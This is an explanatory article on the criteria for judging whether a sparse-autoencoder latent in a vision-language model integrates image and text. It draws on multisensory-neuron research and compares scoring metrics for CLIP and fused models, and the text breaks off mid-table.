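# What criteria should decide that a model feature genuinely integrates two modalities

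## Multisensory neurons, multimodal models and sparse autoencoders

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, most often images and text. Interpretability researchers usually describe what happens inside such a model in terms of features, which are properties the model represents internally. They generally take features to be directions in the space of the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). To look for features, researchers often train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on those activations. Each unit of the sparse autoencoder, called a latent, is an estimate of one feature.

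Suppose that one latent is active when the model receives a photograph of a dog and, separately, when it receives the word "dog", but stays at zero for photographs of cats and the word "cat". A researcher can safely describe this latent as active for dogs in images and in text. Papers often go further and call such a latent cross-modal, but it is much less clear what that adds, because matching a concept across pictures and words is different from combining a picture with a sentence. The evidence so far doesn't test whether the latent combines them, because the model never received a photograph and text together.

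Neuroscientists have faced the same problem since the 1980s with brain cells that respond to both light and sound, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

### Multisensory neurons

A multisensory neuron is a nerve cell whose firing depends on more than one sense. The standard place to find one is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps an animal detect events and turn toward them. *Multisensory integration in the mammalian brain*, a review, describes it as the first brain area where researchers systematically studied such neurons, by recording from single cells in anaesthetized cats. Its upper layers hold a map of visual space, and its deeper layers hold maps of auditory space that line up with the visual one, according to *Nonlinear visuoauditory integration in the mouse superior colliculus*. Many cells in the deep layers receive input from several senses,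 and each cell responds to roughly the same region of space in every sense. A rustle and a movement in the same bush therefore drive the same cells, which send their output to the motor areas that turn the eyes and head.

In *Predictability alters multisensory responses by modulating unisensory inputs*, Smyre, Bean and colleagues (2023) measured the responses of 50 of these neurons in two cats. They showed the animal a bar of light, played it a burst of noise, or did both, with the light 25 milliseconds ahead of the sound because visual signals take longer to reach these cells. They deliberately kept the stimuli weak. For each presentation, they counted the impulses the neuron fired in the first 175 milliseconds and subtracted the number expected from its spontaneous firing.

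V is the mean response to the visual stimulus alone, A is the mean response to the auditory stimulus alone, and VA is the mean response to the two together. Averaged over the 50 neurons, V was 3.6 impulses, A was 3.9 and VA was 8.6.

The averages don't describe every neuron. About 6 percent responded to the light and to the sound but showed no significant enhancement when both came at once. Smyre and colleagues call these neurons "non-integrating". The true share is probably higher, because they deliberately looked for neurons that showed the enhancement. *Experience Creates the Multisensory Transform in the Superior Colliculus* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in cats raised without normal experience of sights and sounds together, neurons respond no more strongly to the combination than to its parts. So a neuron can have working inputs from two senses without responding more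 strongly when both arrive.

The other cells do not all do the same thing either. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, stress that integration "is not any single computation" and varies with the senses and properties involved. For instance, experiments have found that hearing and touch interact for the frequency of a vibration but not for its loudness or duration.

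For a latent, with text in place of sound, the three measurements are its activations for the image alone, the text alone, and the two together. The third can be measured only in some models.

### Dual encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known dual encoder. It consists of two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector x of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector y of the same size. With both vectors scaled to length 1, all that remains is to compute their cosine similarity:

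s = x · y

A high s means that the caption suits the picture. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, with the task of working out which caption belongs to which image. For one image and a batch of candidate captions with similarities s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability that the model assigns to caption i is

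pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the model favours the best match. Training lowers −log p for the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. The web page that introduced the model, OpenAI's *CLIP*, uses the example of sorting photos of dogs from photos of cats by comparing each one with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Take invented similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 and a temperature of 0.05. The first caption then gets a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88.

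The two networks exchange nothing before that final comparison, so the picture and the sentence can't affect each other's vectors. A latent found in CLIP's embeddings therefore has a response to the image alone (V) and to the text alone (the counterpart of A), but CLIP supplies no response to the two together (VA). In *FuseLIP*, Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues (2025) point out that models of this kind cannot turn an image-text pair into a single vector. People who need one either add the two embeddings, possibly with weights, or train a further network to merge them. If they add the embeddings, the "combined response" is just a sum the researcher calculated.

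Even after training, images and their captions lie in different regions of the space, which a flat boundary can separate. This separation is called the modality gap. The formula for pᵢ suggests why the gap can survive training. A constant added to every similarity cancels out, so training has little reason to remove an offset that affects all pairs equally. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this under certain assumptions. The two encoders start out producing two tight, separate clusters, and training aligns the pairs in directions other than the one separating the clusters, so the gap remains. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9 percent of the squared distance between the average image and the average text, across 23 combinations of encoder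 and dataset.

### Fused models

A fused model processes image and text in one stream. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a design in which the model cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and places those vectors among the word vectors. A single transformer, trained to predict the next piece of text, processes the whole sequence. Through attention, each position in the sequence takes in information from other positions, so the activations at a word can depend on the picture.

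Input order matters because, in a strictly left-to-right transformer, a position receives information only from positions before it. If the image comes first, the activations over the image are the same whatever text follows, and only the activations from the text onward can reflect both. A latent could therefore have a VA at the last word of a question but none over the photograph that precedes it.

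Models differ in how early the two modalities meet. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, write the main designs as formulas, which for an image and a text come to the following:

| Design | What it computes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | G(LLM(P₁(E₁(image)), P₂(E₂(text)))) | LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL |
| Mid-fusion | Backbone(C(E₁(image), E₂(text))) | Qwen3-VL, Kimi K2.5 |
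| Early fusion | Transformer(T(image) ∪ T(text)) | Chameleon, Transfusion |

E is an encoder for one modality, P is a small network that translates its output for the language model (LLM), and G is the part that produces the final output. C is any mechanism that feeds the encoded inputs into the shared network. T turns any input directly into tokens, the units of the sequence, so early fusion needs no separate encoders. All these designs count as fused models here because each combines the two inputs inside one network that goes on computing afterwards. Schlarmann and colleagues, however, use "late fusion" differently, to mean merging the finished embeddings from a dual encoder.

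Their own model, FuseLIP, illustrates a computation that a dual encoder cannot perform. It converts an image into 128 tokens, appends the text tokens, and runs one transformer over the combined sequence to produce a single vector. Given a photograph of a person and the question "What color is the headband?", that vector should be close to the vector for "Blue". This requires both inputs, because the photograph alone doesn't single out the headband and the question alone doesn't contain its colour.

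### Sparse autoencoders

The activations of either kind of model are hard to interpret directly because each number helps represent many things. Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that an activation vector is a weighted sum of a few meaningful directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) writes this as x = Σ zᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for nearly every concept on any given input. A sparse autoencoder is trained to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone.

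It begins with an encoder, which multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The result holds one number per latent, the pre-activation. A selection step Π then sets most of these numbers to zero:

z = Π(Wx + b)

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compare several choices of Π. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. JumpReLU replaces every number below a positive threshold with zero, and the threshold can differ between latents. TopK keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. BatchTopK, which they chose, applies the selection to a whole batch of inputs at once, so one input can have more active latents than another.

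The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the decoder direction for latent j. Most real versions also add a constant. Training adjusts W, b and the decoder directions to make the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² small on average. With plain ReLU, researchers usually also penalize the size of z, since otherwise too many latents stay active.

In a toy version, activation vectors have two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents. The rows of W equal the decoder directions, every entry of b is −0.1, and x = (0.9, 0.3). The labels are invented.

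| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation | After ReLU | After TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "dog" | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2, "grass" | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3, "water" | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU, the decoder returns 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2), and the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With TopK, it returns (0.8, 0), and the loss rises to 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If the input changes to (0.1, 0.3), the pre-activations become 0, 0.2 and 0, and TopK keeps the grass latent. The grass latent's pre-activation is 0.2 for both inputs, but it is active only for the second, because TopK keeps one latent and the dog latent's pre-activation was larger for the first. So a zero after TopK can mean either that the model's activations contain nothing in that direction or only that they contain more of something else.

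Real sparse autoencoders are far larger. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained theirs on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from CLIP and three other models. To test consistency, they trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents five times from different random starting points, matched the most similar directions between each pair of runs, and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.16 over all latents but 0.92 over the 512 most heavily used, which carry about 99 percent of the total activation. A dog latent that is often active will probably reappear if someone repeats the training, but a latent for a rare breed may well not.

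The autoencoder's loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but it has no term for whether one latent serves both modalities. The autoencoder can therefore use one latent for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions, a modality split. On a dual encoder, each training example is either an image vector or a text vector, and none combines the two.

### Why the verdict matters

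Claims about single latents feed into claims about what whole models understand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) say they uncover how vision–language models "hierarchically integrate visual and semantic concepts". They trace chains of features with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. They check the result by steering, which means changing a feature's value and observing the effect on the model's output. If the features in such a chain combine picture and text, the model is processing the two jointly, but if each feature only matches a picture to the corresponding word, the model may be converting the image into something close to a caption and then reasoning as it would about any text.

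The word "cross-modal" is used broadly. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in a Claude model that is active for eyes in prose, in faces drawn with keyboard characters, and in SVG, a code for describing pictures. They also turned a smiling face into a frowning one by steering against a "say smile" feature. Every input was text, which they acknowledge with the term "text-based modalities". A reader who saw only the title could easily think the feature is also active for photographs of eyes.

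Whether a latent integrates two modalities matters in practice for steering and monitoring. Pach and colleagues, whose work *SAVERA* (2026) summarizes, showed that changing latents in a vision encoder can change what the attached language model writes, so a wrong label on a latent can lead to a wrong intervention. In monitoring, a company might want to catch requests in which a picture and a sentence are harmless separately but worrying together, such as a photograph of a stranger's front door with the question of how to open it without a key. A latent that is active for doors in photographs and for the word "door" would also flag many harmless requests. The company needs a latent whose activity depends on the combination of that picture and that question, and it can't identify one from a list of the single photographs and single words that activate it.

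## What is being claimed: responding to both, matching or combining

A researcher could call a latent "cross-modal" whether it is active for doors in either modality or only for the door photograph together with the question about the key. The label could mean any of four things:

- The latent responds to both modalities. Some images activate it without text, and some text activates it without an image.
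- The latent matches a concept across them. The images and the text that activate it are about the same thing, which makes it a shared feature.
- One modality modulates it. Adding an image changes its response to text, or adding text changes its response to an image.
- The latent combines the two. Its response to an image and text together depends on what each of them contains, which makes it an integrating feature.

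Neuroscientists had to separate these claims when studies of human infants seemed to conflict with studies of young cats about how early the senses start working together.

### Matching and integration

In a typical experiment, a baby watches two films side by side while a loudspeaker plays the sound of one of them. Babies usually look longer at the film that fits the sound, and they can match a light to a sound by intensity at birth or soon after. Cats seemed to be much slower. One neuron in the superior colliculus of a 20-day-old cat fired no more for combined stimuli than for the more effective stimulus alone. At 30 days, some neurons did fire more for the combination.

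Stein, Burr and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic confusion regarding the development of multisensory integration*, argued that the conflict was more apparent than real, because the two groups were using one term for different processes. They wrote the difference as two formulas:

Integration: C₁C₂ ≠ max(C₁, C₂)

Matching: C₁ = C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the responses to each stimulus alone, and C₁C₂ is the recorded response to both at once, not their product. To match a voice to a face, the brain has to keep the two separate to compare them. Integration instead merges them into a new signal, from which the separate contributions are hard to recover.

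In the matching formula, the equality has to hold between the things the two stimuli stand for, not just between the responses to them. A neuron that fires four impulses for a flash and four for a beep hasn't compared anything. Similarly, a latent that is equally active for a picture and a caption gives little evidence of matching unless the two share a concept and unrelated pictures and captions leave it inactive.

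Stein and colleagues also describe experiments in which monkeys saw a letter or a grating, waited, and then operated a lever if something they touched matched it. Neurons in a touch area of the cortex fired more strongly when the touched pattern matched. Seeing the first pattern had not made those neurons fire, and their activity had not risen during the wait. The animal had probably formed an expectation of what would match, so the visual and touch signals need not have met in those neurons. Similarly, a latent in a fused model could be more active at the word "door" after a picture of a door because an earlier layer compared the two and passed on the result.

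On this account, integration requires more than an association between the two inputs. An animal may quickly learn that moving objects make sounds, but combining sight and sound to judge an object's speed more precisely is harder, because the brain must also allow for how uncertain the estimate from each sense is.

Wang and colleagues raised some cats in complete darkness. All 25 neurons tested in these cats responded to light alone and to sound alone. Presenting both together raised their response by an average of only 6 percent over the more effective stimulus alone, compared with 95 percent for 44 neurons in normally raised cats. According to *The normal environment delays the development of multisensory integration*, dark-reared cats developed this integration within a few weeks if they were exposed to lights and noise bursts together in weekly laboratory sessions, even though they spent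 the rest of their time in the dark. That fits the view that integration depends on a learned association.

The association can hold between any two features that tend to occur together, even if they mean different things, as with a photograph of a locked door and a sentence about lost keys. A latent could combine these two and still fail every test for a shared feature.

### Strict and liberal definitions

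The formula for integration strictly defines a multisensory neuron as one whose response to the combination differs significantly from its response to the more effective part. In *Measuring multisensory integration*, Colonius and Diederich (2017) contrast this with a more liberal definition, which they credit to the neuroscientist Mark Wallace. It includes any neuron that at least two senses can affect, even if one of them only changes the response to the other.

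The reason for the strict version dates from the first recordings in the 1980s, when researchers thought these neurons might be only a shared route from separate senses to the same motor system, with the stronger input determining the response each time. Such a neuron would respond to a light and to a sound without ever combining them.

Invented activations for three latents show what each definition picks out. The text is the question "How do I open this without a key?"

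| Input | Relay latent | Boosted latent | Combining latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Photo of a door alone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo of a cat alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and door | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Question and cat | 2 | 3 | 0 |

All three are multisensory under the liberal definition. The strict definition rejects the relay latent, because its response to a pair is always the larger of its responses to the parts. Adding the door raises its response to the question from 2 to 3, so comparing the pair with the question alone would have wrongly suggested an effect.

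The boosted latent passes the strict test, but each photo raises it by the same amount, so it may be responding only to the presence of an image. The combining latent also passes, but it needs that question with that photo. Passing the test therefore doesn't distinguish modulation from combination. To distinguish them, a researcher has to vary the picture and the text separately, whereas experiments on neurons often use one standard flash and one standard noise.

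Ghosh and Butler's glossary defines integration by its result, a single estimate that is typically more precise and reliable. It uses a separate term, crossmodal enhancement, for a combined response that is stronger than the best unimodal response. Under these definitions, a stronger response is not by itself evidence of integration, because the response could grow without becoming more informative.

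### Neurons that meet one claim and fail another

Many real neurons behave like the relay latent. Merrikhi, Kok and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of multisensory features of two auditory cortical areas*, recorded from the primary auditory cortex (A1) and a higher auditory area, the dorsal zone (DZ), in six anaesthetized cats. They played bursts of noise, flashed a screen and stimulated the whiskers and a forepaw, separately and in combination. The neurons fell into five groups:

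| What the neuron responded to | A1 | DZ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 296 | 113 |
| Light only | 12 | 37 |
| Sound only, but another sense modulated the response | 31 | 33 |
| Two senses, each alone | 241 | 264 |
| Three senses, each alone | 38 | 35 |
| Total | 618 | 482 |

Under the liberal definition, 310 neurons in A1 (50 percent of the total) and 332 in DZ (69 percent) are multisensory because they belong to the last three groups. When Merrikhi and colleagues compared each neuron's combined response with its best single response, only 43.5 percent of the multisensory neurons in A1 and 44.6 percent in DZ showed a significant difference. Even these percentages are inflated by the modulated neurons, which pass automatically because they were put in their group for showing a significant change. Without them, more than 60 percent of the neurons that responded to two or three senses when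 each was presented alone showed no integrated response in either area. Under the strict definition, the multisensory share of all A1 neurons falls from 50 percent to about 22 percent.

Some of these neurons might have integrated other stimuli, because the experimenters used one standard set for every neuron. A nonsignificant difference also doesn't prove that two responses are equal. Still, the experimenters could rule out some simpler explanations. Each stimulus had evoked a response on its own, so it must have reached the part of space to which the neuron responds. In two of the cats, they also varied how long the flash came before the other stimulus, from 20 to 60 milliseconds, and this made no significant difference.

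Merrikhi and colleagues suggest that such neurons may help bind a sight and a sound into one event, because they respond to the sound in the same way with or without the flash. They did not test this, and a neuron that merely followed its stronger input would show the same pattern.

The modulated neurons show the reverse pattern. One neuron in DZ fired 6.7 times a second for the noise, did not respond to the flash, and fired 9.4 times a second when the two came together. It does not count as responding to both, but it passes the strict test for integration.

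Such cases can be common. Colonius and Diederich analysed 84 blocks of recordings from 20 neurons in the superior colliculus. Every block showed a significantly larger response to the combination than to either part, but in 57 of them, one of the two senses produced no response on its own. Researchers who first keep only the latents that are active for each modality alone would discard the equivalent of those 57 blocks, about two thirds of the sample. The discarded latents could easily include one for the door photograph together with the question about the key.

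A study of rats shows how far the labels can drift from the claims. Bieler, Sieben and colleagues (2017), in *Rate and Temporal Coding Convey Multisensory Information in Primary Sensory Cortices*, recorded 262 neurons in the touch cortex and 246 in the visual cortex of anaesthetized Brown Norway rats, while deflecting the whiskers, flashing a light or doing both. They sorted the neurons into five groups:

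- unimodal, responding only to the area's own sense
- cross-modal, responding only to the other sense
- additive multisensory
- nonadditive multisensory
- nonresponsive

The additive group was the largest, but most of its neurons did not add the two responses together. The group includes neurons that responded to touch, to light and to the combination, but whose response to the combination did not differ significantly from their response to the area's own sense alone. Bieler and colleagues' percentages for each layer imply about 215 additive neurons, of which only 24 responded differently to the combination than to that sense alone.

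In their rat study, Bieler and colleagues describe the remaining neurons, which respond to both senses but show no combined effect, as having "subthreshold" multisensory responses. In their cat study, Merrikhi and colleagues use "subthreshold" for neurons that respond to only one sense, but whose response changes when another sense is stimulated too. The rat study has no separate group for neurons like these.

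A unit can also respond to both modalities without its preferences matching. Ghosh and Butler describe "opposite neurons", which might prefer rightward motion when the animal sees it and leftward motion when the balance organs of the inner ear detect it. Such neurons may still be useful. Ghosh and Butler summarize work by Rideaux and colleagues, who disabled units in an artificial network and found that opposite neurons helped the network work out whether two signals came from the same source. A latent that is active for one concept in images and a conflicting one in text could play a similar role, so a researcher shouldn't dismiss it as a failed shared feature without checking.

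### What the architecture allows

The type of model limits which of these claims anyone can test. A dual encoder such as CLIP encodes images and texts separately. *A Survey of Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (2022) notes that this lets a company compute the vectors for its images and texts in advance and store them. To compare 1,000 images with 1,000 captions, a dual encoder needs 2,000 encodings, while a model that encodes each pair jointly needs a million. But an image vector computed separately can't depend on the caption it is later compared with.

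A latent in CLIP's embeddings can respond to both images and text and match a concept across them. But text can't change the latent's response to an image, so the latent never combines the two. No evidence from CLIP could therefore support a claim that such a latent integrates the two modalities.

Someone might object that the similarity score does depend on both inputs. *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) classes the dot product behind it as a "shallow" interaction between the modalities. A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to see what kind of interaction this is. Suppose that it rewrites the image vector x as Σ zⱼdⱼ and the text vector y as Σ wₖdₖ, using the same decoder directions for both. Leaving aside reconstruction error and any added constant, the score is

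x · y ≈ Σⱼ Σₖ zⱼwₖ(dⱼ · dₖ)

If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, every term with j ≠ k is zero and the score is Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ. A dog latent with activation 0.8 for the photograph and 0.5 for the caption then contributes 0.4, and it contributes nothing if either activation is zero. The score therefore tests for a match without changing either activation.

Real directions are not all at right angles, so two different latents can also contribute. Lee and colleagues estimated a cosine distance of 0.42 between the image and text directions for baseball, which means a dot product of 0.58 for directions of length 1. With the same activations, that pair would contribute 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.58, or about 0.23. This contribution is still matching, even though it comes from two latents.

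A fused model accepts an image, a text or both, so it can supply evidence for all four claims, but only at layers where the two inputs have already been combined. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) contrasts two designs. A single-stream model receives the image and the text as one sequence. A dual-stream model such as LXMERT (which, despite the name, is not a dual encoder) first processes each modality in its own stack of layers, and later layers let each stream use information from the other. A latent from one of the separate stacks depends on only one input, so it can support only the claims that a latent from CLIP can. The same is true of a latent from the vision encoder of a late-fusion model such as LLaVA, because that encoder runs before the language model combines its output with the text.

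| Claim | Inputs needed | Evidence that would support it | Where a researcher can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | Images alone and text alone | Some of each activate the latent | Dual encoders and fused models |
| Matches a concept | Images alone and text alone, covering many concepts | The images and text that activate it share a concept, and others leave it inactive | Dual encoders and fused models |
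| One modality modulates it | Each input alone, and the two together | The combined response differs from the larger single response | Fused models, after the inputs meet |
| Combines the two | Each input alone, and pairs in which the image and the text vary separately | The combined response depends on the content of both | Fused models, after the inputs meet |

Even in a fused model, it can be hard to test a latent on an image alone. If the researcher reads the latent at the last word of a question that follows the image, removing the text also removes the place where the latent is read. The researcher can replace the question with a neutral phrase such as "Describe this", but the phrase is also text and may activate the latent itself. The researcher then needs to measure the phrase without the image before attributing the response to the image alone.

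## Scoring whether a feature stands for the same concept in both modalities

Testing whether a latent stands for the same concept in images and text requires only inputs from one modality at a time. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of latents, too many to check by looking through the images and captions that activate each one, so researchers rely on scores. Some scores compare how active a latent is in each modality, and others measure whether it is active for both an image and its caption. A few are meant to measure whether the images and texts that activate it mean the same thing.

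### Scores for balance

Papadimitriou and colleagues define the modality score of latent i as

E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

where E_image[zᵢ] is the latent's average activation over all images, zeros included, and E_text[zᵢ] is its average over all texts. A latent that is active only for images scores 1 and one that is active only for text scores 0. They read a score of about ½ as a sign of a multimodal latent. The two averages come from separate sets of inputs, so the score would be the same if someone shuffled the captions among the images.

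Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, use squared activations instead. They assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation, which they call energy, in both modalities:

E_image[zᵢ²] = E_text[zᵢ²]

They then compute a modality score from these energies and count a latent as bimodal if it scores between 0.05 and 0.95. This range is generous, since a latent at either end has 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other.

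Squaring gives more weight to rare, strong activations. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on 100 of 1,000 images and at strength 10 on 10 of 1,000 captions. Its average activation is 0.1 in both modalities, so its ordinary modality score is 0.5. Its energy, the average squared activation, is 0.1 on images and 1.0 on captions, which gives a score of only 0.09.

Equal energy in both modalities doesn't by itself show that a latent stands for a shared concept, and a latent can stand for one even when its energy is unequal. For example, photographs show the sky far more often than captions mention it, so a latent that stands for the sky in both could be much more active for images.

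The Modality Dominance Score, from Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, takes a ratio for each image-caption pair and then averages the ratios over M pairs:

R = (1/M) Σₘ |z_image,m| / (|z_image,m| + |z_text,m|)

The modality score and the dominance score can differ because the first is a ratio of averages and the second is an average of ratios. If one pair has activations of 9 for the image and 1 for the caption, and another has 1 and 3, the modality score is 10/14, or 0.71, but the dominance score is (0.90 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.58. The dominance score also uses absolute values, which matters because Yan and colleagues mainly apply it to the individual numbers in CLIP's embeddings, and these can be negative. A number that is +2 for every image and −2 for every caption scores 0.5, although it separates the modalities perfectly.

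### Scores for matched pairs

A balanced latent may still respond to unrelated things in the two modalities. For example, in a set of 1,000 image-caption pairs, a latent might have an activation of 1 on 100 images and 100 captions, and 0 on the rest. Its balance scores don't depend on how many of those images and captions come from the same pairs.

Correlation does depend on this. If u is the latent's activation for the image in a pair and v is its activation for the caption, the Pearson correlation is

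r = (E[uv] − E[u]E[v]) / (σᵤσᵥ)

where σᵤ and σᵥ are the standard deviations. Here both averages are 0.1 and both variances are 0.09. If the latent is active for both halves of 50 pairs, E[uv] is 0.05 and r is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.44.

| Pairs with both halves active | Modality score | Dominance score | Energy, images and text | Correlation | Bridge score with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
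| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | −0.11 | 0 |

Chance would produce ten shared pairs, since a tenth of a tenth of 1,000 is 10. The latent in the last row could be active for dogs in photographs and for the weather in captions. So balance alone can't show that a latent stands for a shared concept.

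The dominance scores in the table leave out pairs in which both halves are zero, because the formula gives 0/0 for them. CLIP's own numbers are rarely exactly zero, but a latent is zero for most inputs. Counting those pairs as 0 would lower the score in the top row from 0.5 to 0.05, making a perfectly balanced latent look dominated by text.

Correlation has the opposite weakness because it ignores how strongly a latent activates in one modality relative to the other. If the latent in the top row were active at strength 0.01 for captions instead of 1, its correlation would still be 1, although its modality score would be 0.99. A modest correlation is also weak evidence against a match, because captions leave things out. A photograph of a dog in a park may have a caption that mentions only the park, and a good dog latent would then be active for the photograph but not the caption.

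Lee and colleagues trained one autoencoder on images and another on text, then correlated every latent in the first with every latent in the second. They treat a high correlation as a proxy for shared meaning. Their two baseball latents have a correlation of 0.67. If those latents were as common as the one in the example, about 70 of the 100 images and captions would belong together.

The bridge score also compares two latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues multiply how strongly the latents are active together on matching pairs by the similarity of their decoder directions:

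Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption)] × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

CLIP's similarity score is approximately a sum of such terms, so Bᵢⱼ is roughly the average amount that latent i in the image and latent j in the caption together contribute to the similarity of a matching pair.

This makes the bridge score useful when an autoencoder has split one concept into an image latent and a text latent, as ordinary autoencoders often do. Their modality scores are 1 and 0, so each looks irrelevant to the other modality. If both are active at strength 1 on the same 100 pairs, and their directions have a dot product of 0.58, as they do for baseball, their bridge score is 0.1 × 0.58, or 0.058.

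However, the bridge score doesn't correct for chance. A latent that is active at strength 1 for every image and every caption has a bridge score of 1 with itself, ten times that of the latent in the top row, even though it can't help tell one input from another. Its correlation is undefined because its activation never varies. Doubling all the activations quadruples the bridge score, so scores from different autoencoders aren't directly comparable.

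Dhimoïla and colleagues add a version that needs no matched pairs. It replaces the co-activation term with the plan that turns the images' distribution of energy across latents into the text's with the least total movement, where moving energy between similar directions counts as a small movement. A latent with the same share of the energy in both modalities can keep it, which counts as no movement. This version can therefore give the same result for every row of the table, just as the balance scores do.

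### Comparing what the examples mean

Even a high correlation doesn't show that a latent stands for one concept. Imagine a latent that activates for beaches in images and for holidays in text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 captioned photographs show beaches, and 80 of those have captions that mention a holiday, as do 20 of the other captions. The correlation is (0.08 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.78, which is higher than for Lee and colleagues' baseball latents.

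A further check is to look at the images and texts that activate the latent most strongly. If every image shows a beach but the texts include "two weeks of annual leave", the mismatch is easy to see. Doing this for thousands of latents requires an automatic measure of meaning.

One such measure is the multimodal monosemanticity score of Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*. They collect every image and every text in a held-out set that activates the latent, with activations aᵢ and bⱼ. A separate multimodal encoder, not the one under study, then supplies the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of each image to each text. The score is a weighted average of these similarities:

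Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼSᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ

The images and texts don't have to be paired. In a made-up example, a latent has activation 3 for a photograph of a beach, 1 for a photograph of a harbour, 2 for the text "a sandy beach" and 1 for the text "our summer holiday".

| Image and text | Weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Beach, "a sandy beach" | 6 | 0.30 |
| Beach, "our summer holiday" | 3 | 0.22 |
| Harbour, "a sandy beach" | 2 | 0.20 |
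| Harbour, "our summer holiday" | 1 | 0.16 |

The score is 3.02/12, or about 0.25. Kaushik and colleagues set it to 0 for a latent that is active in only one modality, and they treat higher scores as a sign that the concept is more multimodal. But a positive score alone is weak evidence of a shared concept, because unrelated images and texts can also have a positive similarity. A researcher would need to compare it with the score for randomly chosen images and texts under the same encoder.

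The score also depends on the choice of encoder. Kaushik and colleagues adapted theirs from the image-only score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which measures similarity with the image encoder DINOv2. Comparing an image with a text requires an encoder that handles both, and such encoders usually learn from images and their captions. If beach photographs often came with holiday captions in the training data, the encoder may rate the two as similar, and the score will then miss the mismatch it should detect.

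Another method compares written explanations of what a feature means in each modality. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that collects masked images and masked passages of text that strongly activate a latent, infers a meaning from each set and checks whether the two agree. The paper reports that existing vision–language models often produce poor descriptions when simply asked to summarize the examples. With the paper's modified autoencoder, the share of latents with consistent explanations rose by 4.3 percent at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision–language model.

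Researchers can also start from a concept and look for latents that respond to it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) takes an ImageNet object class and compares the most active 1 percent of latents for its images with the most active 1 percent for its text, in the fused model LLaVA 1.5. The two sets overlap for most of the classes examined, though the paper presents this result as preliminary and qualitative. Two random sets of that size would share only about 1 percent of their latents, but latents that are active for almost everything would appear in both sets whatever the class. Comparing the images of one class with the text of another would show how much of the overlap comes from these always-active latents.

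### Sorting CLIP's features by modality

Yan and colleagues used their dominance score to sort the numbers in CLIP's embeddings, which they call features, into three groups. Features that score more than one standard deviation below the mean across all features are text-dominant, those more than one above it are image-dominant, and the rest are "cross-modal". On about 15,000 image-caption pairs, this method classified 82 percent of CLIP's features as cross-modal.

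That percentage depends heavily on the rule. About 68 percent of the values in any bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so most features would count as cross-modal even if all of them favoured images. The label means only that a feature's balance between the two modalities is typical for that model.

To test the groups, Yan and colleagues deleted each group from the embeddings of a larger CLIP model and trained simple classifiers on what remained. For comparison, they deleted equal numbers of random features.

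| Features deleted | Number | Accuracy on images: group, random | Accuracy on text: group, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 75.0%, 75.7% | 70.2%, 69.4% |
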